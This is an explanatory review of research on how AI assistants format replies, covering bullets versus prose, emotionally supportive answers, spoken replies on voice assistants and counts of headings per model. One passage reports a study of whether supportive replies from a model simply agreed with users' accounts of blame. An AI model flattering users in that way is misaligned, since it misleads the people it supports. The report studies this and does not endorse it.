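*Increases understanding, memory, satisfaction* (2023), an article by the writing-training company Wylie Communications, attributes a 47% improvement to "just" adding some bullets and bold type. The gain is large, and the experiment behind it changed the layout separately from the length and tone. But the score combines speed, accuracy, memory and satisfaction, so it doesn't mean that people understood 47% more.

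One of the experiment's memory questions asked people to name tourist attractions they remembered from the site. Attractions with visitor numbers suit a list because they are parallel items that a reader may want to look up. The experiment shows that bullets help people find and remember such items, but it can't show how bullets affect an argument, because a list of parks and museums doesn't contain one.

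A follow-up article, *Applying Writing Guidelines to Web Pages*, reports a 159% gain after a rewrite of web pages from Sun, a computer company. The rewrite changed length, layout and tone together, so this larger gain doesn't show the effect of layout alone.

### Does this apply to a 100-word reply?

The experiments on headings used long texts with many topics, where a reader could lose track of the organisation. A 100-word reply takes about 25 seconds to read and usually has one topic, which the person named in their question. A heading that repeats the question gives them nothing new to organise or remember.

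The results on scanning are harder to dismiss, but they may apply less to chat than to web pages. *Follow web standards*, a page of the US government's advice on plain language, recommends keeping a page to 110 words or fewer if writers want users to read half of them. If chat users read the same way, they would miss about half of even a short reply, and bolding the important half might help. But the figure is an estimate from how long people stayed on web pages, which they often open without knowing whether the answer is there and leave when it isn't. Someone in a chat has asked for the reply and is waiting for it, so they have a better reason to read it through.

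In the Nebraska experiment, cutting the text in half helped slightly more than making it easy to scan. A writer can do both on a website, but in a short chat reply, a heading, labels and a closing takeaway can easily add more words than they save, as they did in the reply about daylight saving time. The reader then loses some of the benefit of a short answer.

None of this rules out structure in long replies. A 900-word comparison of mortgage types is much more like a web page than a remark in conversation, and the person may come back to it several times. The evidence from Lorch and Nielsen probably applies there, though the reasoning within each part still needs its connectives. (Listeners need them even more.)

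### Studies of AI answers

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tested how well people understood the same chat answer in bullets and in prose. A psychology or medical journal may have published one. Several recent studies are similar enough to be useful.

For *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues asked undergraduates to check AI-written solutions to school maths problems. Each student checked ten solutions, nine of which contained an error, and saw them all in the same format. One group got ordinary step-by-step text. The others got text in separate highlighted steps, a version resembling computer code, or a graph that connected each quantity to the ones calculated from it. The analysis covered 125 students.

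Students who read the plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% for the separate steps, 82.5% for the code and 85.6% for the graph. These scores are an imperfect measure, since a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Finding the faulty step is a better test, and students did this 66.1% of the time with plain text, 79.3% with separate steps and 85.2% with the graph.

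This result favours structure, and the graph is particularly interesting because its lines show which steps depend on which. Layout can evidently show such relations when designed to, but a bulleted list has no lines between its items. However, Zhou and colleagues also gave every group except the plain-text one coloured numbers, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution, any of which could have helped. The differences in accuracy between the three new formats were not statistically significant. The paper also prints the same test result for accuracy, error-finding and speed, so at least two of the three are almost certainly wrong.

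Evidence from ordinary use is more mixed. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that US users of ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed to share. They looked for two signs of trouble: users repeating or rewording an earlier request, and users saying they didn't understand the answer. They measured formatting as the number of list items, headings, bold phrases and decorative emojis per 30 words. By this measure, the daylight saving reply scores 5.3, with eight elements in 45 words.

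Each extra formatting element per 30 words was associated with 10% higher odds that a user would repeat a request in conversations about money, and 12% higher odds in conversations about health. But the odds that a user would call the answer confusing were 22% lower in health conversations and 9% lower in money conversations, though the 9% difference could be due to chance. These figures are adjusted for topic, type of task, reply length and assistant.

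Heavily formatted answers may look clear but more often fail to give people what they wanted, or models may use more formatting for questions that people tend to ask twice. Wang and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the formats at random. Their two signs would also miss the kind of error that lost connectives are predicted to cause. Someone who wrongly thinks a jacket must be unworn, recent and faulty to be returned will keep it and have no reason to say they're confused.

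Other researchers have treated structure as a sign of clarity without testing whether it is one. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, counted headings, bullets, numbered points and bold text in ChatGPT's replies to US adults, and used the total as a measure of the replies' readability and clarity. They then asked people about the quality of the replies and their own views on the subject. People often like structured replies, but that doesn't show that they understand them better.

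A direct test would not be difficult. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read texts in either the original or an AI-simplified version, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. The same method would work for layout. Researchers could write each piece of advice in four versions, as prose or bullets and with or without connectives, and give each reader one of them. For the job offer, they could ask what the reply recommends if the company refuses to waive the trial. If readers did as well with bullets as with prose when both had connectives, the harm would come from leaving out the connectives, not from the layout. They should also ask how long the journey takes, since readers of the bullets might find that answer faster.

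## Emotional conversations

A reader can understand every bullet in a reply and still feel badly treated by it. Suppose someone writes to a chat assistant late at night: "I shouted at my brother on the phone. Mum's been in hospital for three weeks and he hasn't visited once. I go every day after work. I can't stop crying." One possible reply is:

> ### Managing Caregiver Stress
>
> * **Rest:** Take tomorrow evening off from the hospital
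> * **Communication:** Text your brother and ask him to visit on Saturday
> * **Support:** Ask a nurse whether the ward has a family support worker

The same advice in prose could be:

> You've been at the hospital every day after work for three weeks, with no help from your brother. Anyone would be worn out. If you can, it might help to take tomorrow evening off, because the nurses will be there with your mum. Once you've slept, you could text your brother and ask him to visit on Saturday. A nurse could also tell you whether the ward has a family support worker.

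The objection to bulleted replies is that they treat the person as a problem and offer solutions before showing any understanding.

The complaint about processing is largely about layout. "Managing Caregiver Stress" could be the title of a leaflet for anyone, and the reply puts the quarrel with the brother under "Communication". The complaint about timing is about the words and their order, because the three suggestions would come just as early in plain sentences, and a line of sympathy above the bullets would fix the timing without changing the layout. The prose reply differs from the bulleted one in both layout and timing, so people who prefer it may be responding more to its first two sentences than to the missing bullets.

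### Advice that comes too early

Research on supportive conversation backs the complaint about timing. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which people felt heard when the other person invited them to say more, acknowledged their feelings and showed understanding. Unsolicited advice made them feel less heard. In the team's own experiment, 968 people tried to comfort an AI model playing someone with a problem such as a lost job. Participants who received personal feedback from an AI coach then gave less advice and asked more questions, and independent raters found this kind of conversation more empathic. But the coaching changed several habits at once, so it's unclear how much giving less advice mattered.

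In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), 17 licensed therapists answered messages from two fictional clients, and chatbots answered the same messages in May 2024. On average, the chatbots wrote 1,415 words and the therapists 393. The chatbots made more suggestions than the therapists (7.4 compared with 3.0) but asked for more detail less often (3.4 times compared with 6.6).

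The therapists also read conversations with ChatGPT and two companion apps, Pi and Replika. One said that a good counsellor shouldn't give clients "action items", because this stops them making their own decisions. Another thought a "step by step plan" would skip over what the situation meant to the client. The therapists seem to have disliked the plans themselves, regardless of formatting, since the remark about action items concerned Replika, whose replies another therapist found much more humanlike than ChatGPT's.

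Somewhat newer models also write long replies. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested four models in 28 conversations in which they advised simulated caregivers who had just learned that a relative had dementia. The models wrote between 1.8 and 3.3 words for each word from the caregiver, and their average turn ranged from 276 to 587 words. At 240 words a minute, 587 words take almost two and a half minutes to read. This is a lot for someone in shock, because acute stress leaves less attention and working memory for new information.

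All four models also tended to move to solutions before exploring the situation, but they never rushed past an emotion. An AI model made both judgements, and the caregivers weren't real, so the findings need checking with people. If they hold, the objection needs a small correction, because these models acknowledge what someone feels but start advising before learning much about the situation.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated AI answers above human therapists' answers for clarity, respect and supportiveness, but were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information.

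### A template for sympathy

AI replies acknowledge a feeling and then give advice so regularly that the pattern can be written as a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 3,265 replies from six AI models with 1,290 from people, all answering Reddit posts by people looking for support. The researchers sorted phrases into ten "tactics" by what they do. The examples below are for the person whose mother is in hospital.

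| Tactic | Letter in the template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | I'm so sorry. |
| Paraphrasing | P | You've been there every day after work. |
| Validation | V | Anyone would be worn out. |
| Empowerment | E | You've coped so well. |
| Reappraisal | R | One bad phone call won't end things with him. |
| Advice | A | Take tomorrow evening off. |
| Information | I | Many wards have a family support worker. |
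| Self-disclosure | None | I shouted at my sister when Dad was ill. |
| Assistance | None | I can drive you there on Friday. |
| Questioning | None | How is your mum doing? |

The first of two studies used 303 replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 290 from people with degrees in psychology or a related field. Human coders marked the tactics phrase by phrase. Other people rated each reply's empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The second study covered 2,962 replies from newer models and 1,000 popular Reddit comments. An AI model coded the tactics, and the researchers did not collect ratings.

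To find recurring patterns, Gueorguieva and colleagues turned each reply into a string of letters and borrowed a notation that programmers use to search text. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more times", and a question mark means "once or not at all". So `[PV]+` matches P, V, PV or PVPV. The shortest form of the template, which has to match from the start of a reply, is:

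    X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+

A suitable reply in an emotional conversation may open with an expression of feeling. It then paraphrases or validates what the person said, and perhaps expresses feeling again or offers encouragement, before giving advice, information or more paraphrasing.

The prose reply about the brother is coded PVAIA. It describes the person's three weeks (P), says that anyone would be worn out (V), suggests an evening off (A), gives a reason (I) and ends with more advice (A). The whole reply fits the template. Consecutive pieces of advice count as one A, so the bulleted reply is only A. It doesn't fit because it has no paraphrasing or validation. Adding "Anyone would be worn out" above its heading would make it VA, which fits the template even with all the bullets in place.

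The full template adds blocks of encouragement and advice. The table shows how many replies match the template and how much of a matching reply it covers.

| Writers | Replies that fit | Share of the tactics in those replies |
|---|---|---|
| Models, first study | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| People with psychology training | 40% | 82% |
| Models, second study | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |

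The gap between models and people is large, but the method accounts for some of it. The researchers looked for patterns in the first set of replies, so those replies were likely to fit the template well, and the second set is a fairer test. The template also has no letter for self-disclosure, so a comment that opens with "I went through this with my dad" can't fit it. The models in the first study never claimed personal experience, but 68.2% of the Reddit comments included some.

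The lack of questions is a more serious weakness. In the first study, 0.9% of Qwen2.5's replies included a question, compared with 5.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 10.9% for Llama 3.1. The models were told to write a single reply of 100 to 150 words, so they had less reason to ask than they would in a chat. But a model that doesn't ask can't find out whether the brother lives abroad or is on speaking terms with his mother.

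### Visible and hidden structure

A model could follow Anthropic's rule against formatting in emotional conversations and still use the same template every time, such as sympathy, then advice, then encouragement. Removing headings, bullets and bold labels doesn't change that order, which a reader may notice only after several similar conversations.

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the hidden structure of replies and did not count Markdown. In their sample exchange, GPT-4 Turbo replies to someone whose anger over a video game had become harmful with six numbered items that have bold labels such as "Set Limits" and "Seek Support". The ratings therefore show that people liked replies with this hidden structure, but not whether they preferred them with or without a list.

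The raters were also reading about someone else's problems. Each saw four to eight replies from a mix of people and models, which is too few to grow tired of a template. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* reports that some people who had turned to ChatGPT for support themselves found its replies repetitive and too generic.

*Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also briefly discusses layout. The researchers collected 24,114 posts and 138,758 human replies from 55 Reddit communities, then gave the posts to GPT-4 Turbo without any instructions about style. They read the replies to 50 of the posts closely. GPT-4 Turbo mostly acknowledged the person's difficulty first, then typically gave its suggestions as bullet points. People were more likely to use their own experience to develop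 one suggestion, and they asked follow-up questions.

Across the whole collection, GPT-4 Turbo's replies were longer, more formal and more alike than the human replies. They used words such as "I" and "my" 70% less often. A reader would need about eleven years of schooling to understand them, by a standard formula, compared with seven for the human replies.

They also contained 47% fewer words about causes, a category that includes "because", but 18% more conjunctions and 68% more words that mark a contrast, such as "but". Only the first of these differences would fit the idea that bullets drop connectives. The replies differed in writer as well as layout, so the comparison can't show what effect the bullets had.

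Software that scores text for empathy rated the AI replies 19% higher than the human ones. But a clinical psychologist on the team gave 100 AI replies an average of only 1.82 for emotional attunement on a scale from 1 to 5, because they often relied on stock phrases and missed details of the person's story. The same replies averaged 5.00 for factual accuracy. The psychologist was the only rater and scored no human replies for comparison.

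Ordinary readers can miss things that clinicians notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined whether supportive replies from GPT-5.6 simply agreed with the user's account of who or what was to blame. Lay raters spotted only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters both identified. High ratings for a sympathetic reply are therefore good evidence that people like it, but weaker evidence that it helps them.

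A search of arXiv found no experiment that changed only the layout of a supportive reply. Researchers could adapt the four-version test of the job offer, varying the opening sympathy instead of the connectives and asking readers how understanding each reply seemed. If bullets made no difference in replies that opened with sympathy, the complaint about processing would be much weaker.

### When someone wants clear steps

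Some upset people want instructions. Suppose someone comes home to a broken door and an emptied living room, and types: "We've been burgled. I'm shaking. What do I do first?" A good reply might be:

> Go outside or to a neighbour now, in case someone is still in there.
>
> 1. Call the police.
> 2. Ring your bank if any cards are missing.
> 3. Photograph the damage before you tidy up.
>
> I'm sorry. It's a horrible thing to come home to, and it's normal to be shaking.

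These steps, like the funeral checklist, work well as a list. A short list is even more useful under stress, because someone who can take in very little will probably manage three brief steps better than a paragraph or a list of twelve.

This reply gives advice before sympathy, so it doesn't fit the template. It would also lose marks under the empathy criteria in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which include "Validating Before Problem-Solving". That criterion suits the person crying about their brother, but not someone who may have a burglar in their flat.

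The therapists who spoke to Scholich and colleagues normally avoid telling clients what to do, but become direct when a client may be in danger. For a fictional client who began to express suicidal thoughts, one therapist said the emergency number should probably be in the first sentence, because someone under that much stress won't read a long reply. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number, and two of those gave it late. A number in the last bullet of a section called "Resources" would be almost as easy to miss.

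Most messages are less clear than this, but their wording usually contains some clues. Chi and colleagues compared posts from Reddit communities for venting with posts from communities for advice. They excluded posts that used words such as "vent" or "advice", but GPT-5.6 was still more soothing towards people who were venting, so it must have picked up the difference from the rest of the message. The study didn't check whether the layout of the model's replies changed too.

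Developers can tell a model to act on such clues. Under the prompt for *MindTailor* (2026), an emotional support system, the model should give very little advice when someone mainly needs company, and brief validation followed by specific suggestions when they want advice. Its replies should be shorter for people in high distress.

If the message doesn't make clear whether the person wants advice, the assistant can ask, "Do you want to work out what to do, or would you rather just talk about it?" The person crying about their brother hadn't asked for advice, so a sentence of sympathy followed by this question might have been better than either the bulleted reply or the prose one.

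## Voice assistants

The language model behind a smart speaker may format its answers with headings, bullets and tables, even though the listener can't see them. Text-to-speech software then reads the formatted text aloud, and the result can be hard to follow.

### From text to sound

Many voice assistants are a chain of three programs. One turns the person's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech engine reads the reply out. Suppose someone packing a suitcase asks, "What do I need to do to the flat before I go away in January?" The model might write:

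> ### Before You Leave
>
> * **Fridge:** Throw out the milk
> * **Bins:** Empty them
> * **Plugs:** Unplug the kettle
> * **Heating:** Set it to 12 degrees so the pipes don't freeze
> * **Water:** Turn it off at the stopcock
> * **Post:** Ask a neighbour to collect it
> * **Windows:** Lock them

A speech engine may read Markdown marks aloud if nothing removes them first. This reply has 38 marks (three hash signs and 35 asterisks) and only 43 words. In *HA Voice PE*, a user of Home Assistant, free home-control software, complains of hearing "asterisk emphasis asterisk" despite having told the Google model not to use Markdown or asterisks. In *ChatGPT tts ** Asterisk Asterix*, another user had told ChatGPT to be a British valet called Alfred and to reply in plain text. ChatGPT still put double asterisks around every list item, and the speech engine read them out.

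Some software cleans the text first. By default, Vapi, a platform for building voice agents, writes out prices in words and removes underscores, backticks and tildes, although the step that removes Markdown leaves asterisks in place.

Deleting the Markdown symbols before a reply is read aloud can make list items run together. Bullets rarely end in a full stop, and a speech engine may not pause at the end of a line. It usually does pause at a colon, so in this reply the pauses would come after labels such as "Bins" and "Plugs" instead of before them. The listener would hear "throw out the milk bins", then "empty them plugs", and later "don't freeze water".

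| Layout | If the engine reads the marks | If software deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Hash hash hash before you leave" | The heading joins the first item: "Before you leave fridge" |
| Bullet with a bold label | "Asterisk asterisk asterisk fridge" | The label joins the item before it: "Throw out the milk bins" |
| Row in a table of phones | "Vertical bar 400 vertical bar 20" | The listener hears "400, 20" and has to remember what each column was |

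Some newer models produce speech directly, so developers have no finished text to clean before it is spoken. One answer in the Amazon support forum thread *Amazon Nova Sonic 2 speaks special characters in voice output* explains that such a model probably produces the sound and the text at the same time. It suggests removing Markdown from any information developers pass to the model and telling the model to write only for speech.

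### What a listener can't do

Someone reading a list on a screen can see how long it is, skip to any item, and look back at earlier ones. Speech is gone once it is spoken, and the speaker sets the order and pace. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) calls speech "serial and transient" and cites earlier research that found listening takes more mental effort than reading.

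The person with the suitcase therefore has to listen to the items about the milk, the bins and the kettle before hearing about the pipes, without knowing how many items are left. They can interrupt, but they can't skip an item until they know what it is. If they miss one, they have to remember enough to ask about it or hear the whole list again. The heading can't help them find an item again, because there is no text to look at.

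Screen readers, which read a screen aloud to blind people, are an exception. Unlike smart speakers, they let users jump between headings or list items by pressing a key, so a properly rendered heading can be useful in a long chat reply.

### The same replies, read and heard

Cho and colleagues tested whether people judge a reply differently when they hear it rather than read it. They took 80 requests from a public collection after removing any that people would be unlikely to say aloud, such as requests for code, and keeping questions like "How do I start running?" The replies came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

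GPT-4 answered the requests, and Amazon's speech engine Polly turned its answers into audio. Three people rated each reply from 0 to 2 on six qualities. The raters did a reading task and a listening task in random order, and couldn't see the text of the replies they heard.

| Quality | Average when read | Average when heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
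| Accuracy | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The drops in the last three rows are statistically significant. Raters could mark a reply down for being too short or too long, but 90% of the lower scores for length went to replies that were too long. Of the lower scores for information, 87.5% went to replies that contained too much.

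The words were the same in both tasks, so the difference came from hearing them. Ratings for length fell most, while ratings for ease of understanding fell by only 0.07. People may have found the spoken replies more tiresome than confusing, although they only rated how easy a reply seemed to understand and were not tested on its content.

The survey didn't compare lists with paragraphs of the same length, and a long paragraph would probably have scored lower too. The scores therefore show that replies written for reading do worse as speech, but not how much of this is due to bullets rather than length.

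### What listeners preferred

Assistants usually learn from the preferences of people who read their replies, so Cho and colleagues collected preferences from people who listened to them. They produced more than 20,000 pairs of replies, using different models, instructions and settings so that some replies would suit speech better than others. The 71 participants had to hear the request and both replies in full before choosing between them.

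The researchers used these choices to train two small open models, Falcon and OLMo. They also wrote a system prompt based on advice from the radio industry, which favours simple words, one idea per sentence, and few names and numbers. The prompt rules out parentheses, lists and anything else that can't be spoken. If an answer has many steps, the model should give the first three to five and then ask whether the person is ready for more.

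When the small models had the prompt, some sample replies and the training, listeners preferred their answers to the original models', or called it a tie, about three-quarters of the time (76.2% in the paper's abstract, 75.3% in its introduction). The rate was 88.3% for a version of GPT-4 that had the prompt and sample replies but no extra training. Counting ties inflates these figures, since two identical replies would score 100%. Each comparison also used only 60 pairs.

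The prompt cut GPT-4's average reply from 182 words to 37, or from 73 seconds of speech to 15 at 150 words a minute. It also cut unpronounceable characters, such as asterisks and brackets, from 35 per reply to fewer than one. Because the prompt changed so much at once, we can't tell from the 88.3% how much the lists mattered.

In one comparison, two versions of Falcon had the same prompt and sample replies, but only one version had also been trained on listeners' choices. When listeners preferred the trained version, their reasons included a better follow-up question in 37% of cases, a more conversational tone in 28%, a shorter answer in 26%, and the absence of a list in 12%. For example, when someone asked for three animals that lay eggs, the losing reply was a numbered list of "Chicken", "Frog" and "Turtle". The 12% probably understates how much listeners dislike lists, because both versions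 had been prompted not to use them.

Replies can also be too short. When a user asked which nation had once ruled Goa, the trained Falcon answered only "Portugal", and the listener preferred a longer reply from GPT-4 with some background. But even with the prompt and the samples, GPT-4 still produced a list or characters that can't be read aloud in 13.6% of its replies, compared with 1.2% for the trained Falcon.

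### Removing the marks or rewriting the reply

Developers can repair a reply like the one about the flat by removing its marks or by rewriting it for speech. If the software removes the marks carefully and adds the missing pauses, the person hears:

> Before you leave. Fridge. Throw out the milk. Bins. Empty them. Plugs. Unplug the kettle. Heating. Set it to twelve degrees so the pipes don't freeze. Water. Turn it off at the stopcock. Post. Ask a neighbour to collect it. Windows. Lock them.

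A voice can say all of this, but it is still a document. It has the same seven items in the same order, so the advice that could prevent a flood comes after the advice about milk. Rewriting changes both the order and the density:

> The main thing in January is the pipes. It's best to leave the heating on at twelve degrees so they don't freeze, and to turn the water off at the stopcock. There are five smaller jobs, such as throwing out the milk. Would you like those too?

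Both versions have 43 words, but the rewrite asks the listener to remember two jobs instead of seven. If the person says yes, the assistant can group the rest:

> In the kitchen, throw out the milk, empty the bins and unplug the kettle. Then lock the windows and ask a neighbour to collect your post.

The disadvantage is that the person needs another turn to get the whole list, and someone who says no will never hear about the post. Someone with a pen may want all seven jobs at once. An assistant on a phone could speak the short version and show the full list on the screen.

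The rules for preparing speech models' training data differ in how much they change the text. Those in *Audio Interaction Model* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mostly remove marks. They strip out Markdown, bullet symbols and emojis, and turn "#" into "number" or "hash", depending on the context. The model preparing the text must keep it at roughly its original length and may not summarise it, so the reply about the flat would keep all seven jobs.

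*MOSS-Speech* (2025), from the OpenMOSS research team, used GPT-5 to rewrite written questions and answers as speech. Its rules call for cutting answers of more than 200 words to about that length and shortening long sentences, and they let the model add phrases such as "in other words". A table becomes a summary that might begin "First, two CPUs at two hundred dollars each", which keeps each price next to its item.

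Even these rules are fairly lenient, since they wouldn't shorten the reply about the flat, and 200 words still take 80 seconds to say. Another rule puts the reasoning before the answer when a question is complex, which seems wrong for many questions. A listener who wants to know which phone to buy would have to remember several reasons before hearing the recommendation.

### Long lists on the phone

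Business phone agents must often handle long lists, because callers ask about things like flights and appointments. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 tasks in airline customer service, healthcare staff administration and IT support. Software played the callers, and each system attempted every task five times.

GPT-5.2 rated the conciseness of each turn from 1 to 3. Under its instructions, a turn should be about two to four sentences long and summarize any long list. One of the four faults it checks for is reading out a long list in full, or describing several options in too much detail without inviting the caller to ask for more. Confirmation codes are exempt because the caller has to note them down. Stray asterisks fall under a separate measure of whether the text is suitable for speech.

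Conversations averaged 0.78 for conciseness on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about 1% fell below the pass mark of 0.5. Among the seven systems that chain separate programs together, averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.84. These scores are good, but they reflect filler, crowded turns and unnecessary background as well as long lists, so they can't show how often lists were the problem. Each score is also an average over a whole call, so an agent that reads out twenty flights in one turn and is perfectly concise in the other nine still scores 0.9.

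The use of GPT-5.2 as the judge may also have affected the scores. The two systems with the highest averages among those seven use GPT-5.4 models, which are from the same family, and Bogavelli and colleagues warn that a judge may favour its own family. However, the lead over the next system was tiny, and GPT-5.2 agreed with human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

### Advice for developers

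OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* covers gpt-live-1, a voice model that can listen while it speaks and respond to interruptions. The guide advises developers to keep the conversation prompt short, describe the behaviour they want, and let the model choose the wording. For questions like the one about the flat, a developer might write, "Give the most urgent jobs first and offer the rest." This instruction is more useful than "Never use bullets", which a model could follow and still recite the same seven items in a paragraph.

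Spoken replies also need some words that would only delay the answer in writing. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* recommends brief preambles, such as "Let me check that", to avoid an awkward silence while the model works on something complex.

OpenAI's *Seven tips for prompting voice agents with the Realtime API* tells developers to write the model's instructions as short bullets, which OpenAI has found its voice models follow better than long paragraphs. The caller never hears those bullets, so developers can follow this advice and still keep lists out of the replies.

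### Steps and options

Banning lists from spoken replies could go too far, because listeners need steps in order and options kept separate as much as readers do. Someone restarting a router has to unplug it before waiting thirty seconds, and a caller choosing between two flights needs to know where the description of one ends and the other begins.

Words can supply this order. *Voxtral* (2025), a report on speech models from the French company Mistral, includes rules for turning users' written questions into speech. Bullets become "first, second, lastly" or "number one, number two", and nested bullets become a single level, presumably because a listener can't see indentation. The rules don't cover assistants' replies, but the same wording would work there:

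> There are three steps. First, unplug the router. Then wait thirty seconds. After that, plug it back in and tell me when the lights come on.

From the opening sentence, the listener learns how many steps to expect, which a reader could see by glancing at the list. Numbering options also lets a caller answer "the second one" without repeating a departure time. EVA-Bench allows for this by asking its judge to consider whether a structure such as "Option one is" helps the caller.

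Words such as "first" and "second" work best when there are only a few items, because listeners may forget the earlier steps of a long list. For a long procedure such as a recipe, the assistant can give one step at a time and wait for the cook to say "next".

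## How often assistants use headings and lists

Researchers have counted formatting such as headings and bullets in essays, answers to prepared questions and some real conversations. Their results depend on what the models were asked to write and on how the researchers calculated rates from their counts.

### Three measures

For counting, each heading, bullet, numbered item or bold phrase is one element, however many symbols it takes to type. A researcher can report the share of replies with any formatting, the average number of elements per reply, or the number of elements per 1,000 words. These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose two invented models answer the same five questions:

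| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What's the capital of Australia? | 10 words, 1 element | 10 words, none |
| How long should I boil an egg? | 20 words, 2 elements | 20 words, none |
| Can I freeze cheese? | 30 words, 3 elements | 30 words, none |
| What should I call my cat? | 40 words, 4 elements | 40 words, none |
| How do the main types of mortgage compare? | 100 words, none | 900 words, 30 elements |

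Model A formats every small answer and leaves the mortgage comparison plain, while Model B does the reverse.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies with any formatting | 80% | 20% |
| Elements per reply | 2 | 6 |
| Elements per 1,000 words | 50 | 30 |

The number of elements per reply partly reflects length, because long replies have more room for structure. Model B averages three times as many elements per reply as Model A, but all 30 of its elements are in a long comparison, where a reader may well need them. Model A uses three in its answer to a question about cheese. The share of replies with any formatting is closer to what a person asking small questions would notice, but it counts a reply with one bold word the same as a reply with thirty bullets.

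The rate per 1,000 words adjusts for length, but a few elements can inflate it in short replies. The formatted egg reply has four elements (a heading, a bold label and two bullets) in 13 words, or 308 per 1,000. If Model A answered the question about Australia with only the word "Canberra" in bold, the rate would be 1,000, though few readers would call that reply over-formatted.

How much this matters depends on how the rate is calculated. If a researcher averages the rates of Model A's five replies, the bold "Canberra" raises the result from 80 to 260. If the researcher divides total elements by total words, it raises the rate only from 50 to 52. But the second method gives long replies more weight. The mortgage answer supplies 900 of Model B's 1,000 words, so Model B's rate of 30 reveals almost nothing about how it answers small questions.

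### Recognising a model by its layout

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a program could tell which assistant had written a reply. Between November 2024 and February 2025, they collected 11,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using prompts from UltraChat, a collection of largely machine-written dialogues. They counted six elements in each reply: bold text, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks.

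The published curves show how many replies had no headings, one heading, two headings and so on. Claude's curves for bold text and headings have a high peak at zero, so many of its replies had neither. The other four assistants used both more often. In the sample replies, ChatGPT puts a heading at the top and bolds the key point of each numbered item, while Claude uses only simple numbers and bullets.

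The appendix has the same curves for four smaller assistants: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They also differed clearly in how much they used bold text, headings, bullets and numbered lists. Use of italics varied less, although Google's two models, Gemini and Gemma 2, used more than the others in their groups. The curves have no printed averages, so they show which assistants formatted more but not how many headings a typical reply had.

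Sun and colleagues also replaced every word in each reply with "xxx", leaving only the layout, and trained a program to guess which model wrote the reply.

| Models | Random guessing | Layout only | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five large assistants | 20% | 73.1% | 97.1% |
| Four smaller assistants | 25% | 77.7% | 96.3% |
| Base versions of those four | 25% | 38.5% | 87.3% |

An assistant can be identified fairly reliably by its layout, which suggests that each company's models have consistent formatting habits of their own. Layout isn't the main clue, though, because the program still identified 91.4% of the smaller assistants' replies when the researchers told them to write plain text. A recognisable layout also doesn't imply heavy formatting, since a model that never used a heading would be as easy to spot as one that always used three.

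### Ten essays from twelve models

Freeburg reports how often twelve models from five companies used headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists in essays. In February and March 2026, Freeburg asked the models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, without a system prompt. Freeburg then requested each essay again, with instructions that explicitly banned all four elements and asked for only flowing paragraphs.

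| Model | Elements per 1,000 words | With the prose-only instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

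The essays are all of similar length, so short replies can't distort these rates, and each rate is close to the number of elements per essay. Five models used five or six elements per essay, and the other seven used fewer than two.

It's harder to say whether six is too many. Freeburg adds the four kinds of element together, so GPT-4.1's 6.27 could mean six section headings or one list of six bullets. Claude Opus 4.6 used about one element per essay, which could have been a title. Freeburg compared the models' punctuation with that of published human essays but didn't count the humans' headings, so the study gives no human rate for comparison.

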